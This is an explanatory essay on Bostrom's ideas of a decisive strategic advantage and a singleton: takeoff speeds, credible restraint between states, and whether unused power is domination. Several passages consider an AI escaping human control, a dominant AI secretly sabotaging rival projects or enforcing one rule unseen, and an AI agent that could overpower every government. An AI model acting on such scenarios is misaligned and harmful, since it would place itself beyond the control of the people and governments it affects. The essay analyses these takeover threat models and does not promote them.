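# Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton: being able to take over the world versus ruling it

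## The two thresholds and why they are distinguished

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else, in technology and other respects, large enough to let an actor take over the world. A singleton is a world in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced both terms. They appear mostly in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, where the worry is that one company, government or machine could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Bostrom distinguished being able to take over the world from ruling it. An actor might have the ability for years without using it.

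### Superintelligence, takeoff and the leading project

Most of the discussion assumes that superintelligence is possible. The word means an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. This is close to Bostrom's wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the meaning has barely changed since. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for deterrence between states, describes it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Even people who expect superintelligence very soon do not think it is here yet. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

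Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that it might be quick because a machine cleverer than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better successor. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took hours to weeks, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, however, uses only two speeds and counts months to years as "slow". Some writers also use "soft" takeoff to mean a gradual one spread over many projects.

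The speed of a takeoff affects how far the leader can pull ahead. In a fast takeoff, the leader would probably finish before any rival had started. In one that lasted decades, many projects would advance together and none would have an overwhelming lead. Intermediate cases are harder to predict, but Bostrom gave an example of how a modest head start could leave the leader with a far more capable AI even if the takeoffs overlapped. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, and the AI does most of it for the last three. A project with a six-month head start then reaches superintelligence while its nearest rival is still three months short of the point where its AI mostly improves itself.

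The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that leads of this size are likely. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, he argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and even then it would produce about ten trillion dollars' worth of work, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. A commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it. It might be enough to control the right small part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano thought others were more likely to confiscate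 a dominant firm's assets than to let it get away with large-scale theft, but he agreed that a very fast change in capability, especially a surprising one, could produce a decisive strategic advantage. They differ partly in their forecasts about AI and partly over how easily economic weight turns into power over other people.

The leading project is the actor furthest ahead in AI capability. It could be a company, such as Anthropic, which many people in the industry see as the closest to superintelligence, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). It could be a state. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. It could be a coalition, such as the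 group of democracies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has imagined holding "robust military superiority" through AI. Or it could be an AI system that escaped human control or was given control by people. Axios had reported that many inside Anthropic expect humanity to cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei answered that automating particular tasks differs from handing governance to AI, which he opposed.

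The people who build a system may not decide what it does. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, and its scientists answered to the US military and through it to an elected government. Grace adds that if the copies of an AI program worked for thousands of owners with different aims, they could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because no single actor could direct them all.

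### The two definitions

In Bostrom's 2014 book, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such a project would succeed if it tried to take over. Part of its advantage could come from money, troops or geography rather than AI.

How much power a decisive strategic advantage requires depends on the opposition. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may also require much more power than destroying it. A state that could wreck every other country but would be wrecked in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage, and neither does an AI that could destroy humanity only by destroying itself.

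Other writers set the threshold differently. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) require that an actor can get the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and can keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom's wording doesn't require the advantage to last, so a country with a two-year lead might pass his test, if two years were long enough to take over, but fail Patell and Guest's. The idea also has other names. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay widely read in Washington, uses "decisive economic and military advantage", and Amodei uses "robust military superiority". The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term.

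The definition of a singleton is older. It comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that appeared in a journal in 2006. Bostrom borrowed the name from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It would also have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

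The term "singleton" covers more than world governments. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one, but Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine that nobody can threaten or thwart, and even a moral code, if everyone followed it and it included the means of its own enforcement. A singleton does not have to manage daily life. The machine, for example, might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

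An actor with a decisive strategic advantage is able to take over the world but does not necessarily rule it as a singleton, just as someone rich enough to buy every house in a village does not necessarily own them.

### Why keep them apart

Neither condition requires the other. Bostrom describes how a singleton could form without a front-runner. Advanced societies might converge on the same values, or a catastrophic war might build support for common institutions, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. An actor could also have the power to dominate and choose not to use it. Bostrom's rough example is the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons.

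A technological lead produces a singleton only if the agency that holds it acts on it. In the 2005 note, that agency "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up", but it might not do so. Bostrom's 2014 book therefore treats getting the advantage and using it as separate questions, with separate evidence for each.

Pimpale prefers to include willingness in the definition of decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A pathway that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, "can hardly count as a DSA". Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might find that acceptable but a democracy would not, so the weapon would give only the terrorist group a DSA. Pimpale therefore looks for both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology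 while continuing to develop one's own.

Counting willingness as part of the advantage makes sense for Pimpale's purpose, which is to rank weapons by how worrying they are. It is less useful for thinking about restraint, because a government that would never use its power would not have the advantage at all. An election could also create a decisive strategic advantage without any change in technology. Bostrom's definition separates power from intention, so either can change without the other.

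With the terms separated, there are three things to find out:

- Can any actor get a decisive strategic advantage?
- If one does, will a singleton follow?
- If the actor stops there and leaves its power unused, does it already rule in some sense?

The answers affect how far others can trust a promise of restraint. A leading company or country might say that it wants the lead for safety or defence and has no intention of ruling anyone. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable to rivals who fear for their survival and might start a war to prevent an American breakthrough. The basic difficulty is that an aggressive government has every reason to make the same promise, wait until it is strong enough, and then break it.

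This is worse than an ordinary problem of trust between states for two reasons. First, the balance of power shifts after the promise is made. A penalty that looks heavy now may be negligible compared with what the holder could gain later, and the countries that were supposed to impose it may no longer be able to. Second, intentions shift, because officials leave and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very hard to make if rivals were certain that America was about to get the advantage, though perhaps not impossible with enough policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which rivals are unsure what America can do and what it wants, and a modest increase in their confidence might be enough to keep them from attacking.

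They also consider measures that would make the attack itself impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. For instance, American AI systems might lack the dangerous capabilities, or reliably refuse to use them even if the government ordered it. Nobody knows how to build systems that refuse so reliably, and a rival would have to be convinced that no secret system existed elsewhere. But a guarantee would remove the option to attack, whereas a promise leaves the decisive strategic advantage in place and rules out only one use of it.

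Even a perfectly credible promise not to rule would address only part of the concern about concentrated power. Much of that concern is about being ruled. Amodei has warned that countries could use an advantage in AI to gain power over others, possibly creating a "global totalitarian dictatorship" (Tangermann, *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*). Bostrom gives a reason to fear that outcome in particular. A badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, and some of its people may emigrate, but a bad singleton has no competitors and its people have nowhere to go. A promise not to rule, if kept, would prevent all of this. It would not satisfy someone who objects to the power itself, on the ground that everybody else would be living as they please only because one actor allowed it.

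### What can count as evidence

Nobody has demonstrably crossed either threshold. No government has ever had authority over the whole Earth, and the United Nations, the nearest thing to one, mostly advises. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that AI could provide a decisive advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April 2026, goes further, arguing that AI develops continuously, that no single threshold in it confers a decisive advantage, and that the American lead over China has shrunk to two or three months. A short lead is some evidence against a decisive one, but Bostrom's example shows that it could still be decisive if the last stretch of a takeoff is quick. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, written for the American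 research institute RAND, Chessen (2026) sorts strategies for superintelligence into seven types, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions.

The evidence is therefore indirect, and it comes from fields that seldom cite each other. Some conclusions about an actor that holds back follow from the definitions alone. Political philosophers have long argued, mostly without AI in mind, about whether unexercised power is still power over others. Decision theory offers reasons why an agent might use an overwhelming advantage, use it once for a limited purpose, or not use it at all. Researchers have modeled whether anyone could get that far ahead, either through a technological lead during a gradual takeoff or through one country outgrowing the rest of the world. Several states in history were far stronger than their rivals without ruling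 the world, and military analysts have studied whether AI could overcome an opponent's nuclear weapons. The most recent evidence comes from simulated crises in which AI models make the decisions, and from what companies and governments have said they would do with such power.

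## What the definitions imply about an actor that holds back

"Latent singleton" could describe an actor that has a decisive strategic advantage but has not used it to rule, though the term is not established. It implies that such an actor is not already a singleton. Bostrom's definition leaves some room to doubt this, because much of the definition concerns what an agency could do.

### The clauses one by one

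The main clause of Bostrom's definition of a singleton describes a world with one decision-making agency at the top. The other two clauses list powers the agency has, to prevent threats and to control major features of its domain, but it doesn't have to use either. Similarly, every singleton is able to solve global coordination problems, but it might never solve one.

A country that could defeat all its rivals may not satisfy both power clauses, because a singleton must also be able to prevent internal threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that a state which "wins" an AI race may not be able to keep itself stable. A government that could beat every foreign army but not its own generals would lead a country with a decisive strategic advantage, yet could not protect its own supremacy.

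Taxation is another complication. A country that could disarm the rest of the world tomorrow could not tax it right away, because it would have no records of who owns what and nobody to collect the money. It could build an administration over some years, or threaten existing governments until they collected the taxes for it, but it would not have the power to tax until it had done one of these. How much this matters depends on how long that would take, and with a superintelligence to help, it might not take long.

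The main clause of the singleton definition, which requires a single agency at the highest level, is harder to meet. If nearly two hundred governments still decide for themselves whom to tax and when to go to war, the world has no such agency, even if one of them could abolish all the others.

### Three readings

On the broadest reading, any agency that could fend off all challengers and control the major features of the world is a singleton, whatever it does. Sebastian_Hagen, a commenter on Grace's reading guide, used the word in nearly this way, for an entity that has attained ultimate power in society and keeps it. Hagen treated how much of that power the entity uses as a separate matter.

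The ability reading fits the two power clauses, but it doesn't fit how Bostrom uses the word elsewhere. The 2005 note presents a singleton as a "plausible outcome" of one agency getting a decisive lead, which would be odd if the lead already made the agency a singleton. A passage on inequality is stronger evidence. Bostrom imagines a state, an elite group or an individual that gets a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources, and adds that this "might" end with the group forming a singleton. So even an actor that uses its advantage this way may not have formed one. Bostrom also wrote in 2014 that the United States could in theory have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. If the monopoly was decisive, the ability reading implies that the United States already was one.

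The strictest reading takes the main clause literally, so the agency has to govern and others have to obey. Bostrom's barely noticeable machine is a problem for this reading because it might guarantee basic security and do nothing else. If ruling means doing what governments do, such a machine would not count as ruling.

A third reading falls between these two and requires only standing enforcement. The agency maintains at least one condition that binds everyone, and it would stop anyone who tried to break that condition or displace the agency. It doesn't have to give orders or show itself. This reading includes the unnoticed machine and leaves out the United States of the late 1940s, so it fits Bostrom's examples better than the other two.

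A law is still in force when nobody breaks it, so a singleton that nobody challenges can look just like an actor that isn't enforcing anything. A world with a singleton might therefore look the same from outside as a world without one, because the only difference is what the strongest actor would do if someone challenged it. Finding out whether a singleton exists would require learning about that actor's plans as well as its weapons.

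### One leader, four courses

A country that could defeat all its rivals combined might govern the world, enforce a single rule, stay ahead without giving orders, or let them catch up.

An actor that holds back and lets its rivals catch up may lose its decisive strategic advantage sooner than one would expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that doubts the benefits of an AI race, argues that it is quite possible that very advanced AI would overwhelm rivals who have only today's systems but not rivals who are slightly behind. People who favor racing seem to imagine instead that AI at some level of capability gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI one level below. If a small lead is not enough, the leader needs to stay a certain distance ahead, and it loses its advantage when rivals come within that distance, perhaps well before they draw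 level.

On the ability reading, this world had a singleton for a few years and then lost it without a revolt or a treaty, possibly without anyone noticing. That seems wrong. Bostrom wanted the concept because a species that can solve its global coordination problems may develop very differently from one that can't, and an ability that lapses unused would hardly affect how a species develops. On the other two readings, this world never had a singleton.

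An expected lapse does matter to the rivals. Patell and Guest observe that governments which expect to catch up, or to gain some other strategic advantage, need to believe only that the leader will hold back until the balance changes, not forever.

The leader might instead stay ahead without giving orders, either by working faster than everyone else or by holding the others back, for example by sabotaging their laboratories. Sabotage amounts to enforcing an unannounced rule that nobody may catch up, so a leader that relies on it is a singleton on the enforcement reading, while a leader that only works faster is not. A leader that works faster but has also decided to step in if anyone gets close is a borderline case, because it has a rule but has not yet had to enforce it.

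A leader that gives no orders and imposes no limits has to stay ahead of its rivals, and sooner or later it may lose. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a commenter called SteveG doubted that even a dominant AI could rule out rivals. Another AI might survive unnoticed in some niche for tens of thousands of years, improving itself, and finding every such AI would be laborious. Hagen answered that the dominant AI could let others exist, watch them, and interfere only when they became too powerful, which would put a predictable ceiling on what they could acquire. That would probably work, but the dominant AI would then be enforcing a rule.

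The readings differ most on an actor that enforces a single rule. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* considers a leader that forcibly stops all other AI programs, concludes that this would cement its dominance permanently, and cites Bostrom's definition of a singleton there. The conclusion holds only for some rules. A ban on other countries' advanced AI protects the leader's lead, so the leader stays strong enough to enforce it. A ban on biological weapons doesn't protect that lead, so rivals could obey it for thirty years, catch up in everything else, and then ignore it. Even the AI ban would not make dominance permanent if a coup toppled the government that imposed it.

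Hagen's own example was an AI that lets human development continue normally and only blocks existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or something comparably final. Another commenter, TRIZ-Ingenieur, asked how anyone would even know that such an AI existed, and whether people should accept it making war on a secret project to build a dangerous rival. Hagen thought that war was the wrong word. The AI could sabotage the project or contain what it produced, and it might only have to interfere with hardware. On the enforcement reading this AI is clearly a singleton. On the rule reading it is not, since human governments would go on deciding almost everything. (Whether an enforcer with that much power would keep to one rule is a separate question, about motives.)

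A leader that governs the world is a singleton on all three readings, as long as it is also secure at home.

| What the leader does | Ability is enough | Standing enforcement is enough | Actual rule is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets rivals catch up | Yes, until they get close | No | No |
| Stays ahead by working faster | Yes | No, unless it would stop a rival that got close | No |
| Stays ahead by sabotaging rivals | Yes | Yes | No |
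| Enforces one rule | Yes | Yes, if the rule protects its lead | No |
| Governs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A promise of restraint may not settle which of these courses a leader will take. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to "trample" other countries, that is, not to threaten their survival, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could keep such a promise and still forbid everyone else to build advanced AI. Every other country would still exist, but on the enforcement reading the world would have a singleton.

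### Singletons that nobody imposed

Bostrom describes how a moral code could produce a singleton without a front-runner. The code requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people have accepted it and can monitor who complies, outsiders are better off joining, so the code spreads until everyone has adopted it. The result counts as a singleton only if the code also prescribes enough to make world society act in a coordinated way towards some goal, which a universal rule of politeness would not do.

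Bostrom believes that a singleton of some sort will probably form eventually, partly because of a long historical trend toward larger-scale political organization, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international institutions. That trend could lead to a singleton by conquest, or just as well by agreement.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks what could stop competition from deciding humanity's future. He gives the rise of farming as an example of a change that nobody chose. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen that outcome.

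Three conditions could in principle prevent more changes of this kind: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong defensive advantage. A world government is the most obvious singleton, and Assadi allows that it could form voluntarily as well as by conquest. Only conquest would require someone to have a decisive strategic advantage. Coordination among states is harder to classify. Assadi lists it separately from world government, but Bostrom's idea of an agency is so broad that a set of states with effective joint enforcement might well qualify. Coordination might also become easier if people's preferences converged. For instance, Assadi considers that apparent disagreements about values may turn out to be mostly about facts.

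If defenders had a strong advantage, every state could ignore its competitors because none of them could conquer it. The pressure to compete would be gone, even though nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage and there would be no singleton. So if states stopped competing, that would not show that a singleton exists.

How independent the two thresholds are depends on the kind of singleton. Suppose that states agree to set up a world government and give it enough force to defeat any member that rebels. The government now has the means to dominate the world, so it has gained a decisive strategic advantage by becoming a singleton. Usually the advantage comes first. The clearest case of a singleton in which nobody has a decisive strategic advantage is one made of shared values, because everybody is part of it and there is nobody outside for it to have an advantage over.

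### Whether there is one actor at all

Both thresholds apply to a single actor, but a very powerful technology does not necessarily produce one. If copies of an AI work for many different owners, they are not a single actor, and Grace considers this spread among owners the usual outcome for new technologies.

A singleton needs unity only in its final decisions. Bostrom says that it need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect the people who set its course.

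An actor can hold back from taking over the world only if it is able to take over. Suppose that a country's army has the missiles, five of its companies have the best AI, and a takeover would need all six to cooperate. If any one of them would refuse, nobody in that country can take over the world. An observer who added up the country's assets would conclude that it had a decisive strategic advantage, and might admire its restraint, even though nobody there could have chosen to take over.

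Foreign governments may see a company's abilities as part of its home country's power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They could plan a war based on that view even if it were wrong. It could also turn out to be right, because a government can buy what companies have built or take control of the companies.

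Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold is a measure of capability that assumes the actor is already a singleton. According to Grace's next guide, *Superintelligence 8*, a set of capabilities meets the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents.

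The bar is surprisingly low. Present-day humanity has enough intelligence to pass it, and Bostrom suggested that people with stone axes may have passed it 20,000 years ago. A patient civilization with no enemies could postpone every dangerous technology until it had learned to handle it, but humanity lacks the unity and wisdom to do this.

The threshold therefore has little bearing on whether anyone could take over. A decisive strategic advantage is relative to opponents, as the EA Forum entry stresses, and this threshold assumes there are none. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who makes a related objection to Bostrom's view of intelligence. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead more like an elephant, which has a much larger brain than a mouse but no particular power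 over mice.

Still, the threshold gives some further evidence about what Bostrom means by a singleton. A leader that tolerates its rivals has opponents, even if they are certain to lose. By the wording of this definition, it is not a singleton, and it cannot safely proceed as slowly and cautiously as one could, because a rival may be catching up.

### Adding willingness to the definition

Pimpale adds political will to the definition of decisive strategic advantage and replaces the ability to completely dominate the world with the ability to halt rivals' technological development. Pimpale's reasoning is that an actor that can halt its rivals permanently, while still advancing itself, will eventually dominate the world. An actor could have this ability without being able to govern any foreign city.

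This helps in comparing weapons, since it is easier to judge whether a cyberattack could stop a rival's research than whether it could win control of the world. But it also brings the thresholds for a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton close together, because halting all rival development is the sort of rule that makes a leader a singleton on the enforcement reading. Under Pimpale's definition, the only remaining difference is whether the actor plausibly would enforce the rule or actually does.

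Pimpale gives an example that shows how close a decisive strategic advantage can come to a singleton. Countries might sign a treaty to build advanced AI together in one institution, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, with heavy punishments for any country that defected. Pimpale holds that this would give the project's collective leadership a decisive strategic advantage. If the punishments worked, that leadership would already be deciding who in the world may build advanced AI. That looks more like what Bostrom calls a singleton, and it would have arisen without conquest.

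The definition also has the odd result that a government certain never to use its power has no advantage. That would do little to reassure people abroad who worried about the next government, because the weapons would still be there. The word "plausible" makes this less of a problem, because a government that has not decided whether to use its power still has the advantage. But a rival's defense ministry and the government's own voters may disagree about what is plausible. Patell and Guest avoid this difficulty by describing restraint as something a country could choose while it still had the power.

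Pimpale makes another, more helpful distinction between capabilities that still work after everyone has learned of them and capabilities that work only in secret. Nuclear weapons are an example of the first kind, and the mere threat of using one can make others back down. A hidden swarm of drones owned by an AI company would be an example of the second, because the state would neutralize it on finding out. A leader with a public capability can therefore maintain a rule for years without using it. A leader whose advantage depends on secrecy can't threaten anyone with it, so if that leader also holds back, it enforces nothing and is a singleton only on the ability reading. Political philosophers dispute whether a publicly known power constrains people even when its owner makes no threats.

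### A war between singletons

Military writers have adopted Bostrom's term "singleton", and its meaning has shifted. In *The Singleton Paradox*, a US Marine Corps University journal article, Zweibelson (2023) describes a singleton as a future AI that could take over central decision-making for whole organizations and even societies. Zweibelson then discusses a singleton arms race, a war between those who have a working singleton and those trying to develop one, and a total war in which one nation's singleton fights another's.

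By Bostrom's definition, the last of these cannot happen on Earth, because two agencies that can fight each other for supremacy cannot both be the single agency at the top. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, but only if they are too far apart to affect one another. Zweibelson uses the word for a superintelligent AI that belongs to somebody, while Bostrom used it for a kind of world order.

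Zweibelson's article mostly merges the two thresholds in its vocabulary, using the same word for an AI that might win and an AI that has won. But Zweibelson notices the gap in several places. A superintelligent person, Zweibelson writes, would not automatically be a singleton, and a superintelligence might "seek" that status, which implies that it does not have it yet. Zweibelson also separates the arrival of a singleton entity from its exercise of total control, and calls for serious research on the path from one to the other, which is roughly the step from a decisive strategic advantage to a singleton.

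The article also defines a singleton more strictly than Bostrom does. For Zweibelson, a singleton has total control over all aspects of a society, and there is no singleton if people can still change direction against its vision. Bostrom's barely noticeable machine might not qualify. Yet Zweibelson also imagines a singleton that lets societies believe they hold the keys to their own weapons when the keys are fake. A leader that holds back differs from this singleton because it leaves the others with real keys, although the weapons would not save them.

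In Bostrom's terms, a side in the article's wars has a decisive strategic advantage if it has a superintelligent AI and is certain to defeat the side still building one. There will be a singleton if that side wins and stays in charge. If both sides have such machines and either could win, neither has a decisive strategic advantage, and there is no singleton.

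## Whether unused power is already power over others

A country that could defeat everyone else but leaves them alone is not a singleton on most readings of Bostrom's definition, but it might still have power over them. Political philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades, usually using the example of a master and a slave. Most accept that unused power is real, but they disagree about whether it affects the people subject to it.

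### Power as a capacity

The political scientist Robert Dahl studied who ran New Haven in the 1950s by counting whose proposals won in decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. He treated the people with the largest share of the wins as the most influential. This method misses anyone who never takes part in a decision, however much that person could have done. It would miss a country that could conquer the world but had never tried.

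The philosopher Peter Morriss gave the name "exercise fallacy" to the mistake of treating a power as the same thing as its use. A parked car, for example, can still do a hundred miles an hour. The opposite mistake, the vehicle fallacy, is to treat a power as the same thing as the resources behind it. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, gives the example of the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority was not the same as power. So a list of a country's weapons and data centers would not establish that the country had a decisive strategic advantage.

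Lukes himself had earlier confused power with its use. In the 1974 edition of his book, he defined power by saying that A exercises power over B when A affects B contrary to B's interests. In the second edition, he calls this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use or need to use, and because powerful people can also advance the interests of others. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, replied that this admission undermines the position Lukes still wanted to defend, though he agreed that the old definition was flawed.

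Having an unused power doesn't by itself imply having power over anybody. Lukes distinguishes power to do things from power over people, and treats the second as one variety of the first. The ability to conquer a neighbor is a power to do something, but it takes a separate argument to show that it is also power over the neighbor before it is used.

Unused power at least brings responsibility. People who could not have prevented a disaster have an excuse for not doing so, but an actor able to take over the world would seldom have that excuse. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Lukes quotes, thought that what people in commanding positions fail to do often matters more than the decisions they make. If a leading country could easily have stopped a war abroad, its restraint is harder to admire. But an actor can be responsible for failing to help people without ruling them, like a bystander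 who lets a swimmer drown.

### The kindly master

The argument that unused power already affects people comes mainly from republicans, philosophers who take their idea of freedom from the Roman Republic. Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master who lets the slave do anything. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which seems wrong.

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this view, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) is its latest statement. The argument starts from a single choice among several options. Someone interferes with the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), deceiving the chooser about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Anyone who could interfere more or less at will dominates the choice, even if they never interfere, because the chooser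 acts only with their permission. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for talking about politics but lets the worker talk at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty.

Pettit does not think you are unfree as a person just because many people could interfere with some minor choice of yours. He is concerned with power over the basic liberties, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house and managing your own affairs. In his view, you have enough protection if you can look other people in the eye without their power to interfere giving you good reason for fear or deference.

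Goodwill does not end domination, because the slave still depends on the master staying kind. Moral conviction does not end it either. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit, who points out that someone who believes interference is wrong may still come to prefer it, out of weakness or malice. Republicans therefore want external checks that the powerful cannot remove at will.

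An actor that could take over the world but doesn't is in the position of the kindly master. People elsewhere still vote, trade and do research, but only because the actor lets them, and that one government or company could stop them if it changed its mind. Pettit applies the idea to nations as well as individuals. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, he holds that the American colonists had reason enough to revolt because the British crown could tax them without their consent, even though it did not always do so.

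Domination comes in degrees. As Simpson summarizes the view, the degree depends on how much of someone's life the power covers, how important the choices are, and how easily the holder could interfere. An actor whose advantage took two years of hard fighting to use would dominate others less than one whose advantage took an afternoon to use, even if both were certain to succeed. An actor that could disarm every army but could not collect taxes abroad would have more power over foreign governments than over foreign shopkeepers.

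People can be dominated without knowing it, but Pettit thinks that whoever dominates them must know about the power, because someone who doesn't know that they have the means to interfere is not yet able to interfere. Suppose that a company has trained an AI that could overpower every government, and nobody at the company has noticed. The company doesn't dominate anyone, though it may start to once a test reveals what the AI can do. If the AI is an agent and has worked out what it could do, it already dominates everyone, including the company.

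### How likely interference is

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the rival idea that freedom is the absence of interference, and they think it can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* sets out their account, on which how free someone is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere later. An ordinary slave is very unfree, even with a kind master, because the kindness may not last and the law does nothing to stop a cruel master. But where interference is improbable, its mere possibility takes away little freedom.

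Kramer imagines a gentle giant who has overwhelming power but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer says that the giant dominates the neighbors but does not make them less free. An actor with an unused decisive strategic advantage is more like this giant than like a slave's master, because a master usually wants something from the slave. Simpson points out that republican freedom would still be possible if there were no such giants, or if a state could protect the little people from one, as in Lilliput. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would be such a giant, and by definition no state could hold it back.

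Pettit replies that a person under someone's power has reason to worry about both the chance of interference and the power itself. The first worry should shrink as the chance does, but the power remains however unlikely its use. Republicans also argue that, on the probability view, a slave who makes interference less likely by flattering the master becomes freer, though the flattery looks more like a symptom of being unfree.

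Carter and Kramer can answer that a slave who has to flatter has lost an option in the ordinary sense, because he can't do as he likes without flattering anyone. That seems right about the slave, but it doesn't settle the case of the giant, whose neighbors never have to flatter anybody. On the probability view the neighbors have lost almost no freedom, while on Pettit's view they live by the giant's permission.

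The probability view is less reassuring about a restrained superpower than it sounds. If the superpower has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning on everyone else, the chance that it does so within fifty years is about 40 per cent. Someone who cares only about probabilities could therefore worry as much as Pettit does, though unlike Pettit they would stop worrying if the probability became negligible.

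Kramer accepts that the giant dominates people and denies only that this reduces their freedom. The dispute is therefore mostly about harm, and both sides can agree that an unused decisive strategic advantage is already power over others.

Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering in the 2026 paper, thinks the real harm is inferiority. A stronger person subordinates a weaker one if the stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or if the weaker person submits out of fear or gratitude, so either of them can help end the relation by changing their attitude. Pettit illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald is full of goodwill and regrets the power the law gives him over his wife, he no longer subordinates her, but he still dominates her.

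On Kolodny's account, a leader could keep from wronging others by how it behaves, for instance by refusing gifts and deference. But Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, so the account fits a dictator or a chief executive better than a country or an AI.

### Coalitions and single actors

Another objection is that the republican argument proves too much. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) make this objection to a related view in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, arguing that if the mere possibility of constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere. Simpson reaches a similar result by considering power that people could use only by working together.

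Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. Suppose one wants to interfere and the other two are kind and refuse. The slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, since only one of them would have to join the first. Now suppose all three are kind. The slave is safer, but only because of what the masters happen to want, and it would still be prudent to stay on good terms with them. Republicans already hold that goodwill doesn't make anyone free, so they can hardly say that the third master's kindness does.

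He also gives a more realistic case, in which a Dalit man, from the group once called untouchable, draws water from a village well that higher castes use too. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Even if every villager has sincerely given up caste prejudice, only their convictions keep them from attacking him together.

Some group of other people could overpower nearly anyone, including presidents and generals, and the same is true of countries. If a possible coalition is enough for domination, then every country is already dominated by the rest, and a world with one overwhelming power is not special in this respect.

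Republicans cannot simply deny that unorganized groups have powers, because in their own theory the people keep the state in check by being able to resist it together. Simpson concludes that republicans should stop demanding external checks. He argues that if freedom is possible at all, it must be compatible with living among people who could gang up on you but are decent enough not to.

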